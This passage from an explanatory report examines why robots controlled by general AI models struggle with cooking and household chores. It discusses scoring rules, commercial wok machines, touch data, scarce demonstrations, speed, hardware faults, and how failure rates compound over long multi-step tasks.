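$$U = q \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{30 - t}{15}\right)\right)$$

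where $t$ is the serving time in minutes. Toast after ten minutes scores 0.5. Toast and an egg after 20 minutes score 0.8 × 10/15 = 0.53, and the full breakfast after 25 minutes scores only 0.33. Food that has burned at any point earns nothing.

The check also covers unstated duties, such as closing the fridge within a minute and turning off an empty burner within two minutes. In another run, GPT-6 Astra left the fridge open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to a table. The fridge was closed by the end, so a check of the final scene would have missed this.

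The numbers are only illustrations, and a designer still has much to decide. The example counts food as cooked when its centre reaches 70 degrees. A yolk is firm at that temperature, so this check would reject runny eggs even for someone who likes them that way.

### Robots that cook now

In November 2026, Tau Robotics founder Alexander Koch posted a video of a humanoid robot making a burger (Edwards, 2026, *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*). The robot unpacks bags, prepares the ingredients, cooks the food, puts the burger together and tidies up in one uncut take, shown at four times normal speed. But Koch said that a remote human operator guides the control system at different levels. The video shows that the robot's body can do the work with a person's help, but not how much the robot could do alone.

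General models do badly at similar jobs. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports on Robots' Last Exam, a test based on real jobs such as making milk tea and coffee and working at a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on physical control.

Restaurants in more than 300 Chinese cities use cooking machines from a single manufacturer, according to the company. China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026) reports that the company's latest model, the Xinchushi X7, makes chilli fried pork in just over two minutes. The machine has a 50-centimetre iron wok and a heater that reaches 300 degrees in 15 seconds. The company says the X7 keeps the wok within one degree of the target temperature and precisely controls the cooking time and the amounts of oil and seasoning.

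The machine works by narrowing the task until sensors can measure what matters. A chef develops a dish, and the company turns the recipe into a list of temperatures, times and quantities. People judge the taste during development, so the machine only has to match the numbers. For seasoning, one of the hardest skills in the table to score, it dispenses a set amount. The fixed wok also removes much of the physical difficulty, because the machine never has to find a pan or slide a spatula under anything.

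This depends on the ingredients being much the same each time. The pork isn't at the same temperature as the wok, and thicker slices take longer to cook. A restaurant can solve this by cutting all its pork to the same thickness, but a household robot has to cook whatever is in the fridge.

The wok machine is good evidence that difficulty measuring the cooking process limits automatic cooking, because automatic cooking became practical once the machine's designers made everything measurable. It also shows that a machine can cook well without learning to cook.

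### Touch, data, speed, hardware and length

Several other explanations for what robots can't do compete with scoring and simulation, or overlap with them.

In 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks emphasized the lack of touch data. People feel an egg slip or a knife catch, but most recordings for training robots contain only images and movements. The SenseTime-led trials offer some support for his view. GPT-6 Astra received no direct measurement of the strain it was putting on a robot hand, so the finger joints stalled under load and heated to 62 degrees, which ended the attempt.

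Ember-0 is evidence against a lack of touch as the main explanation. Its arms have no touch sensors, yet success doubled in two months, including on tasks such as moving a potato chip without crushing it. Cameras can also replace touch to some extent. While a two-armed robot was putting a flower in a vase, the hand holding the stem blocked its own camera, so GPT-6 Astra moved the other arm until that arm's camera had the vase in view. A lack of touch could still explain some of the remaining failures, and plugs are a likely example. Adding touch is also partly a simulation problem, because simulators approximate contact forces and simulated touch would have the same errors.

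The scarcity of demonstrations is a better-supported explanation. The robot company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on jobs such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes the robots had never entered. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%. A policy with the same hardware and task data, but without the broad pretraining, succeeded 9% of the time, so the comparison shows directly how much additional data can help. Figure ran the test itself, though the evaluation was blind.

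Robots need so many demonstrations partly because it is hard for them to learn by practice, so the two limits help explain the shortage of data. More recordings will help a cooking robot only if they capture the information the cook relied on. Even a thousand videos of frying eggs would not record the yolk's temperature, and a cook who takes the egg off at the right moment may be judging by the sound of the pan, which silent video leaves out.

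The egg burned because the models were slow, and researchers disagree about how much speed will matter. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that a single large model could plausibly do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton objected that Astra is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too big to run on board a robot. Delays are shrinking. In Ember-0, the average wait for a new set of movements fell from 15 seconds to 10.1 between the two versions, though that is still a long time when food is in a hot pan.

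Speed alone doesn't make a robot capable, however. The SenseTime-led researchers compared GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a much faster vision-language-action model, on the simulated RoboDojo tasks, where simulated time stops while a model computes, so a slow model isn't penalized.

| What controlled the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 16% |
| π0.5 proposing movements, Astra reviewing four at a time | 26% |
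| GPT-6 Astra with notes from demonstrations | 30% |
| π0.5 proposing, Astra reviewing with notes | 54% |

The fast model did worst, and the slow one failed most of the time by itself, even with the clock paused. Combining the two with demonstrations worked best, so missing knowledge explains more of these failures than slowness does. In a kitchen, a robot would need both the knowledge and the speed. Playground finds that the best general model fully finishes one in ten of RoboDojo's hardest real tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. If progress continues for a year at the rate seen since September, the best model would finish about nine in ten for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

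Hardware faults ended some of the SenseTime-led trials. A joint fault stopped two of the three plug attempts on one arm, and an overheating torso stopped both attempts at collecting flowers. Such faults aren't inevitable, since Memo spent weeks in 20 homes without a hardware failure. The burger video is also evidence that hardware isn't the main limit. If a robot can make a burger with a person guiding it, its motors and hands are good enough for the task, and whatever it lacks when working alone lies mostly in its control system. However, one successful take doesn't show that the hardware would withstand repeated use.

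The length of a recipe causes failures even when every step is fairly reliable. If a meal takes twelve steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole meal succeeds

$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

or 54% of the time, assuming that the steps fail independently. For the meal to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to work 99.1% of the time. This helps explain why language models can place single objects well and still fail at whole chores. In a simulated tidying task, GPT-6 Astra had already put away a laptop and hung up a pair of headphones. It then went back to adjust an earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand.

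Long tasks become much easier if the robot can notice a failure and try again. With one retry per step, each step works 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of the time, and all twelve succeed 97% of the time. Now suppose that three of the steps cannot be retried: cracking the egg, salting it and taking it off the heat. The meal then succeeds 0.95³ × 0.9975⁹ ≈ 84% of the time, and those three steps cause most of the failures. All three depend on the condition or taste of the food, which rewards and simulators capture least well.
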